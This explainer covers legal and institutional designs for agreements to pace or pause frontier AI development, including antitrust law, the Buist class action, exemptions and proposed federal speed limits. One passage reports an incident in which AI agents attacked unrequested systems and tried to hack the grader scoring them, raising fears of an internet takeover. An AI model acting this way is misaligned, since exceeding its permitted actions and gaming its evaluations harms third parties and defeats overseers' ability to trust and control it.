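# Legal and institutional designs for an agreement to restrain advanced AI development

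## What is an agreement to restrain AI development, and why would it need law?

An agreement to restrain AI development, or restraint agreement, is a commitment between companies or between states to slow, cap or halt specified kinds of work on artificial intelligence. The idea became more prominent in the AI debate in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, if that ever became necessary. They also conceded that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A restraint agreement is meant to solve this problem.

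### Frontier models and the computing behind them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model. Computers run it on examples or tasks, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

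Compute means both the computing work needed to train and run a model and the hardware that does it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at full speed for 100 days, do about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators like this measure because they can count chips and operations, whereas "capability" is hard to define. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), called training compute a good proxy for a model's power and said that most researchers agreed. The proxy is imperfect because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two countries, points out that the same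 hardware serves customers, trains stronger models and runs safety research.

Much of the present urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company had not reached the full version, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, but by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. If models speed up the research that produces better models, a small lead can widen quickly and human supervisors have less time at each step. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, has published work disputing that this process would produce an autonomous, all-powerful system.

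### Pacing, pausing and halting

Pacing slows the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, one of several calls by company leaders that September, describes an approach in which training continues, but companies take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead defines pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. A company that finished its safety work early could continue under Amodei's definition but might have to wait under the AI Futures Project's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has complained that "pacing" is vague and could cover many different measures, which seems fair.

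A halt stops specified development until stated conditions are met, and a pause is a halt intended to be short. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is an indefinite halt because it has no set end date. It would not cover ordinary AI products.

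Stopping training does not by itself stop anyone from buying chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months throughout a pause, so developers would end a two-year pause with sixteen times the computing capacity they had at the start.

### Three levels of agreement

An agreement among the companies themselves is in theory the quickest route, but it binds only those who sign. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all agreed to slow down, their smaller American rivals and every Chinese developer could carry on. Competition law is a further obstacle, because regulators and courts are very suspicious of rivals who promise each other to hold back products.

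A single country can pass a law that binds every developer on its territory, willing or not, but the law doesn't bind developers abroad, and domestic developers may move there. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead countries to compete to offer the lightest regulation.

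How much a one-country limit would achieve depends on where foreign progress comes from. *America First* discusses the claim that Chinese developers advance largely by training on the outputs of American models. If so, slowing the American frontier might also slow the Chinese one without a treaty. The essay presents this as speculation and calls for someone to measure the dependence. In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's spillovers, and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower that relies entirely on its own research and has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Gan's numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of China.

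States can also agree with one another. Only a treaty reaches foreign developers, but it normally binds governments, and each government then needs national law to bind its own companies. A treaty doesn't bind states that refuse to join, and anyone who can move to one of those states can avoid the restrictions. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause are international. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

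### Why each developer races

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are how much each values the outcome, with A's listed first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer slowing together (3 each) to racing together (1 each). If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point either way, whatever A believes about B. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not help, because a developer that expects the other to keep the promise still does best by breaking its own.

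The incentives change if the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a hurried, unsupervised system is likely to harm its own maker. If B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing, so A slows. If B races, A still does better to race. Both slowing and both racing are now stable, and the problem is one of assurance, since each would slow if it were confident that the other would. If B slows with probability p, slowing is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. A therefore does better to slow when p is greater than one half.

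Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, make this comparison in general terms. They were writing about adequate investment in safety rather than slowing development itself, but the same logic applies. They found five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other side will cooperate (a higher p in the table), a larger gain from cooperating together (raising the 3), a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone (raising the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting someone else's restraint (lowering the 4), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (lowering the 1). They also note that an assurance problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Any change to the payoffs that solves the dilemma would also solve the assurance problem, but not the reverse.

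### Which game is it?

Supporters of an agreement between states tend to see an assurance problem. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the argument made by people who want the United States to race, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of such a system would also threaten the state that built it, and whoever did control it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts and legislature. These risks reduce the value of racing alone. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table reverses the last pair, which is inconsistent with the argument in the text.) With these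 payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is better than one in nine, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough.

The sceptics see a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic's essay contains elements of both views. The company expects that it would slow or pause if others verifiably did, as a player in an assurance problem would. But it also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead.

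An agreement to restrain AI development may be possible even if the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes they do, with payoffs of 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a mutual race and 0.6 for being left behind. He still finds that an agreement can hold, as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each side no more than it gains from cooperating.

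Roussel and colleagues work out which game states are playing instead of assuming it. In their model, two states differ in capability, and a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. Both race if they fear it too little, and this is most likely when they are nearly equal in capability. Intermediate levels of fear produce either the assurance problem or a case in which the leader wants to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues favour a moratorium but concede that the room for one currently looks limited. They rest their hopes on evidence that fear of losing control is growing.

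No one has measured these payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the national values in his model. The two camps disagree about how much a lead is worth and how likely a disaster is, and each state acts on its own guesses about both.

The answer may also differ between companies and governments, and the prisoner's dilemma seems to describe companies better. A company that slows down loses customers and investors, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in safety as a result. A government has to count more of that harm as its own.

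Law can help in either game. In a prisoner's dilemma, something must make racing alone less attractive, and a penalty of more than one point for the lone racer would turn the first table into an assurance problem. Where developers lack assurance that others will hold back, law can require them to report what they are doing and give inspectors the right to check.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if that did not happen (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

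No developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was plainly because none could be confident that the others would follow. The institute had hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure, and it argued that nobody "wins" by building an uncontrollable system. This is the assurance view, but the letter provided no means of assurance, since it named no inspector and no penalty.

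The episode is an imperfect test, though. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for a different reason, namely that the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A developer who believed that would have kept training even if its rivals had stopped. Felstead's verdict that the letter "changed nothing" is also slightly overstated. Six months later, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute pointed to a tougher draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, although it's hard to know how much of this the letter caused.

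Three years later, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, rather than an immediate pause, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

### What an agreement has to settle

Those tools would have to serve an agreement with definite terms, and there are five things to settle.

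1. What it limits. The choices include training runs above some number of FLOP, models above some level of capability, research that automates AI development, and the stock of chips. The 2023 letter said "more powerful than GPT-4" and gave no figure.

2. Whom it binds. Each extra party leaves the others less exposed, but makes the agreement harder to conclude.

3. Who checks. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. An inspector therefore needs access that companies and armed forces will be reluctant to give.

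4. What follows a breach. Before anyone can respond, somebody has to decide that a breach has occurred, and the accused will probably deny it.

5. How it changes or ends. A fixed period such as six months is simple, but may run out before the danger has passed. A condition avoids that problem and raises another, since somebody must judge when it has been met. The October 2025 statement makes scientific consensus the test for lifting its ban, without naming who would declare that the consensus exists.

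## Can competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and two of his main competitors endorsed it within hours. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up AI progress since roughly that summer. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

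His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working for several weeks with Anthropic and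 with Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis heads.

The only definite promise in these replies concerned evaluators. Neither Altman nor Musk named a rate of progress, a date or a model. This matters legally because a limit on the rate of progress holds back products, while letting an outsider watch the work does not. Amodei wrote of this part of his plan that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold safety conversations. Governments would only have to permit these conversations, not take part in them.

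### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main American law against cartels is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

Courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. For example, two carmakers that jointly develop a battery can argue that neither would have built it alone. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without hearing any justification. If two bakeries agree to bake no more than a thousand loaves a day each, their reasons don't matter, because baking fewer loaves raises prices and that is almost always the purpose of such an agreement.

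A joint pause looks a lot like the bakers' agreement. Competitors promise one another to stop developing and releasing products, and their customers keep paying for older models. Felstead, a legal researcher, points out that limits on output are the standard example of what antitrust law exists to prevent. He quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se because the probability of harm "is so high".

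In the same case, the justices made an exception to the per se rule for the college sports association, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. They applied the rule of reason instead, and the association still lost. AI developers would find it hard to claim even this exception, since each can build a model without the others' consent.

### Would safety count as a justification?

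If a court did apply the rule of reason, the companies would argue that the pause prevents disasters, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that competition in its own industry is dangerous.

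The usual argument for a pause is very close to the one the engineers made. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", a phrase the engineers could have used.

A safety argument has a better chance if it can be restated as an argument about competition. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, so a shared test might help them choose and give developers a reason to improve. An anonymous antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. That may well be right for testing, but it doesn't help much with an agreement to stop work, because such an agreement leaves customers with less to choose from.

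Felstead sees one way around the 1978 decision. Badly engineered buildings mostly hurt the people who use them, but a catastrophe caused by AI would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. He doesn't think a company's lawyers would want to rely on this argument. A losing defendant pays treble damages, three times the harm that the plaintiffs prove. More class actions may follow, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has decided not to. Felstead warned in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

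### A pausing scheme in three versions

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The most developed proposal comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, and Felstead uses it to show where the line between lawful and unlawful pauses might fall. In their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and find ways to contain it, and work resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds.

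Suppose developers A, B and C have models of similar strength, and A's newest model turns out to give real help to someone making a pathogen.

In the voluntary version, A stops and publishes what it found. B and C then decide for themselves whether to stop, under whatever pressure the public puts on them. Felstead sees little legal danger in this, because nobody has agreed to anything. But if C carries on, it faces no penalty, and A has lost ground by being careful. The 2023 pause letter had the same weakness.

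In the formal version, the three have signed a contract. A must notify the others, B and C must stop comparable work, and a company that breaks the terms faces a consequence. This gives A some assurance that it won't be stopping alone. It also gives a plaintiff a signed document in which competitors promise to reduce what they supply, and Felstead thinks a court could well find the contract illegal per se.

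In the third version, A, B and C each sign a separate contract with a mutual auditor, an outside body that runs the tests and orders pauses based on its technical findings. The companies need not discuss timing with one another. Felstead considers this more defensible but not safe. When A fails a test, B and C still have to hold back their own products, so the separate contracts work much like a single agreement. Courts have treated separate contracts this way before. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

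Whatever makes a pause effective also helps prove that the companies agreed to it. A written commitment, a duty to notify, inspections and a penalty for cheating can all assure developers that the others will stop, and each is also evidence of an agreement and its terms. The companies could keep the arrangement vague to protect themselves in court, but then they would have to guess what their rivals will do.

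### Delay by one company

Section 1 does not apply to a company that slows down on its own. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If OpenAI made that decision alone, there was no agreement and therefore no violation, however long customers had to wait. The company also had no assurance that its competitors would slow down too.

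Several companies may lawfully slow down at the same time if each decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. From the outside, a delay that a company chose alone looks the same as one it promised to a rival, so what the companies' executives have said to each other matters a great deal. They said much of it publicly in September 2026.

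### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The suit accuses the companies of agreeing to slow how fast they improve their competing products. The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan, they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

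Every fact in the plaintiffs' complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report, and they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, and the next day Lehane confirmed the weeks of joint work. The plaintiffs argue that the companies asked for a waiver because they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

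The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under the per se rule they don't need to, because a sincere motive is no defence. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI regulation. That concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may jointly lobby for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

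The case has at least two weak points. Altman's specific promise was to admit evaluators, and a court may find that general agreement on the need for pacing is not a commitment to slow any product. The plaintiffs will also have to show that they lost something by comparing the models they got with better ones that nobody released. Lehane's statement seems the most dangerous for the defendants because it describes actual joint work, but the danger depends on what that work was. If the companies were comparing test methods, the rule of reason should apply. If they discussed when to train or release particular models, they are much closer to the bakers. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

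### The request for an exemption

Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No such exemption had become law by the time the consumers sued.

Accounts differ on how much the companies want. Amodei's waiver would cover certain safety conversations. But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That exemption would go much further than the waiver, because it would let companies agree to hold back products as well as talk about safety.

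The administration reacted badly to both. By "moat-digging" it meant that the leading companies were trying to protect their position from competitors. President Trump had already dismissed the premise of Amodei's essay as a "sick conspiracy" and said that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, a personal blog. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

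Critics outside the government have made the same charge. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown tends to preserve companies' relative positions, which benefits the leader most. The participants would also save money, because each could spend less on its next model without fearing that a rival would overtake it. Amodei's own essay gives the critics some support, since he describes the chance to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as an advantage of coordinated pacing.

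One can reply that an agreement is meant to protect its participants from one another, so the fact that it does is no evidence of whether their fears are genuine. Amodei also offered to let outsiders inside his company before anyone else had promised anything, which would be unusual for someone organising a cartel. Felstead takes a middle position. He thinks that suspicion of agreements among competitors is well founded and that AI companies should get no general exemption, but that lawmakers could create a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent its use as cover for ordinary collusion.

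The terms of a proposed agreement are probably better evidence of whether it would work as a cartel than the motives of the companies signing it. An agreement would be poorly suited to that purpose if it stopped work only after a failed safety test, let outsiders run the test, was open to smaller developers, and left prices and customers alone. But if the four largest companies agreed on release dates, they would have an effective cartel even if everyone who signed was sincerely afraid of the technology.

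### Five ways to make coordination lawful

Lawyers and researchers have suggested several remedies, which protect the companies from different plaintiffs. A promise by the federal government not to sue, for example, would not have stopped the consumers in *Buist* from doing so.

| Remedy | Who grants it | Effect on federal agencies | Effect on private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | The agency says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | They can still sue |
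| New guidance | Both agencies | The agencies say how they would analyse a type of agreement | They can still sue, though judges may find the guidance persuasive |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | President and Attorney General | Participants gain a legal defence | Participants gain a legal defence |
| Narrow exemption | Congress | No liability for the conduct it covers | No liability for the conduct it covers |
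| Statutory duty to stop | Congress | Companies that obey are not conspiring | Companies that obey are not conspiring |

The business review letter is the most modest remedy. Companies describe a proposal to the Justice Department, which says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly. Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey favour this route, and one said the replies would have to be prompt. The procedure covers proposed conduct, so it is poorly suited to cooperation that began weeks earlier.

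General guidance would help more companies at once. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants any new version to explain when the rule of reason would apply to an agreement to pause. An expert in the survey prefers guidance to legislation because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when the technology changes. That also makes guidance less reliable for a company planning a pause of several years.

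The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, already lets the President invite companies to make a voluntary agreement if conditions pose a direct threat to national defence. The Attorney General must first consult the chair of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that act within the agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the act mainly to increase production, and a president would have to argue that developing AI more slowly serves national defence, the opposite of what Trump was arguing in September 2026.

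Informal encouragement from officials would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known about their scheme to support prices and had tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that Congress could model an exemption on the one that already lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats. This would suit Amodei's request well, since it would protect conversations about dangerous capabilities and failed tests. It would not cover a joint pause, because agreeing to produce less goes beyond sharing information. Congress would have to write a broader exemption for that, and the experts in the survey almost unanimously opposed any special exemption. One feared that lawmakers would lock in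 rules that technology then made obsolete. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

A statutory duty would avoid the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold, the companies would need no agreement with one another. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and also the least likely in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts similarly argued that the government should regulate the major developers in advance because they had already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public.

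Some cooperation can go ahead without any of these remedies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. He is probably right about shared testing and research. A binding agreement to stop is harder to defend, and only the last three remedies in the table would protect it from a private lawsuit.

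### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their products. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from making agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development", which closely describes pacing.

Article 101 allows a defence that American courts refuse in per se cases. Even a serious restriction of competition is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. Companies could argue that a slower pace leads to better and safer technology. If every frontier developer took part, the requirement to preserve competition would be the hardest to meet.

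They also could not get an answer in advance the way Amodei hopes to in Washington. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

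## How could national law impose and keep a limit?

A national law that limits every developer avoids the antitrust problem. Legislators can apply the limit before a model is trained, when its developer starts using it for further research, or before it is released. They can write a fixed rule into the statute or let an agency judge each model.

### Five forms of limit

| Limit | Who decides | Evidence | Sanction | Appeal |
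|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | An agency | The developer's plans and tests of earlier models | Fines or prison for unlicensed training | Court review of a refusal |
| Licence before release | An agency, often after outside tests | Tests of the finished model | A blocked or withdrawn model | Court review of the block |
| Ban above a threshold | Congress | A count of FLOP, or proof of a capability | Prosecution | The trial, or a challenge to the law itself |
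| Speed limit on AI-run research | Congress sets a waiting period, which an agency may extend | Records of which models did which research | Fines | Court review of a fine or an extension |
| Dormant power | Whoever declares that the trigger has occurred | Whatever the trigger specifies | That of the limit it activates | Court review of the declaration |

The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets an American company challenge an agency's decision in federal court, unless another statute provides its own appeal process. The judges ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers. A case can take a year or more, so a developer that wins may still have fallen behind its competitors.

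Requiring a licence before training lets an agency intervene earliest but with the weakest evidence, because the model doesn't exist yet and the agency has to predict what it will be able to do.

Requiring a licence before release lets testers examine the finished model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed this requirement in June 2026, citing the Federal Aviation Administration as an example. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

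OpenAI's own blueprint, published eight days earlier, would also make testing compulsory. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the federal evaluator could not block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting. Khan concludes that the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's staffing.

Neither plan would limit what a developer does with a model it does not release. That is a serious gap if the main worry is recursive self-improvement, because an unreleased model can still do AI research.

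A ban leaves less room for lobbying over individual models, but Congress has to define in advance what it forbids. A definition based on capability lasts longer than a FLOP count, which soon goes out of date, but it is less clear and leaves more room for legal disputes.

Congress could instead pass a law now that grants a power to be used only once a stated condition is met. The Communications Act already contains such a power, which lets the president close or take over communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. This approach may suit legislators who don't think a limit is necessary yet. But a president who opposes limits won't activate the power, so the approach fails under that president if nobody else can activate it.

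An automatic trigger has a different weakness, because it would depend on data held mostly by the developers. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If Congress had tied a dormant limit to that threshold, the limit might now be in force, but Anthropic would also have had a strong reason not to disclose that it had met the threshold.

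### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay on the plan, describes most of the details. The law would have five parts:

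1. Risk assessment. A company assesses each frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators. They check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
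4. A speed limit. A company has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Pacing. An agency blocks models that reach specified capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

Parekh argues that the second and fifth parts together come close to a licence to train, and that this is the most far-reaching idea in the essay. It is a large change from June, when Amodei asked only for control over releases. In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows it down.

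The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait's effect depends on how much better the new model is at research than its predecessor. If the new model works twice as fast, researchers using the older one during a 90-day wait get done what the new one could have done in 45 days, so they lose 45 days.

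The limit would matter more if AI research became very fast. Each model has to wait before it can help build a successor, so a 90-day wait would allow only about four successive generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however quickly the models work. That would prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which each generation takes days.

The waiting period applies only to "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could train a series of slightly better models and claim that none of them qualifies. If the law exempted safety research, a developer could also present capabilities research as safety research. Somebody would have to separate the two, which would be hard because some work, such as a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning, could serve both.

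Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh, it still allows safety and security work during the wait. The Straits Times reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

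Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from a system that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. That total assumes no progress during the waits. If each new model merely doubles the speed of research, the gain is 42 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should delay unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. His calculation is a fair criticism of Anthropic's experiment, but it applies less to the proposed law, which would make every frontier company wait at least four times as long.

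The theory behind the plan is Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He concedes that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He also criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that the company has to race towards superintelligence to stay in front, which makes its competitors race too.

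This disagreement matters for the fifth principle because an agency can match safety to capability only if someone knows how to make a more capable model safe. If nobody does, an agency that applied the principle honestly would have to refuse every model above the threshold, which would turn pacing into the halt that Amodei rejects.

### The bills in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It combines three of the forms in the table: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and a federal approval requirement after that. Developers would submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar,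 Sanders* (2026). The department could inspect their data centres and would decide which systems count as "advanced", raising or lowering the threshold as the technology changes. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that penalties include prison sentences of up to 20 years and ten-year bans from working in the industry.

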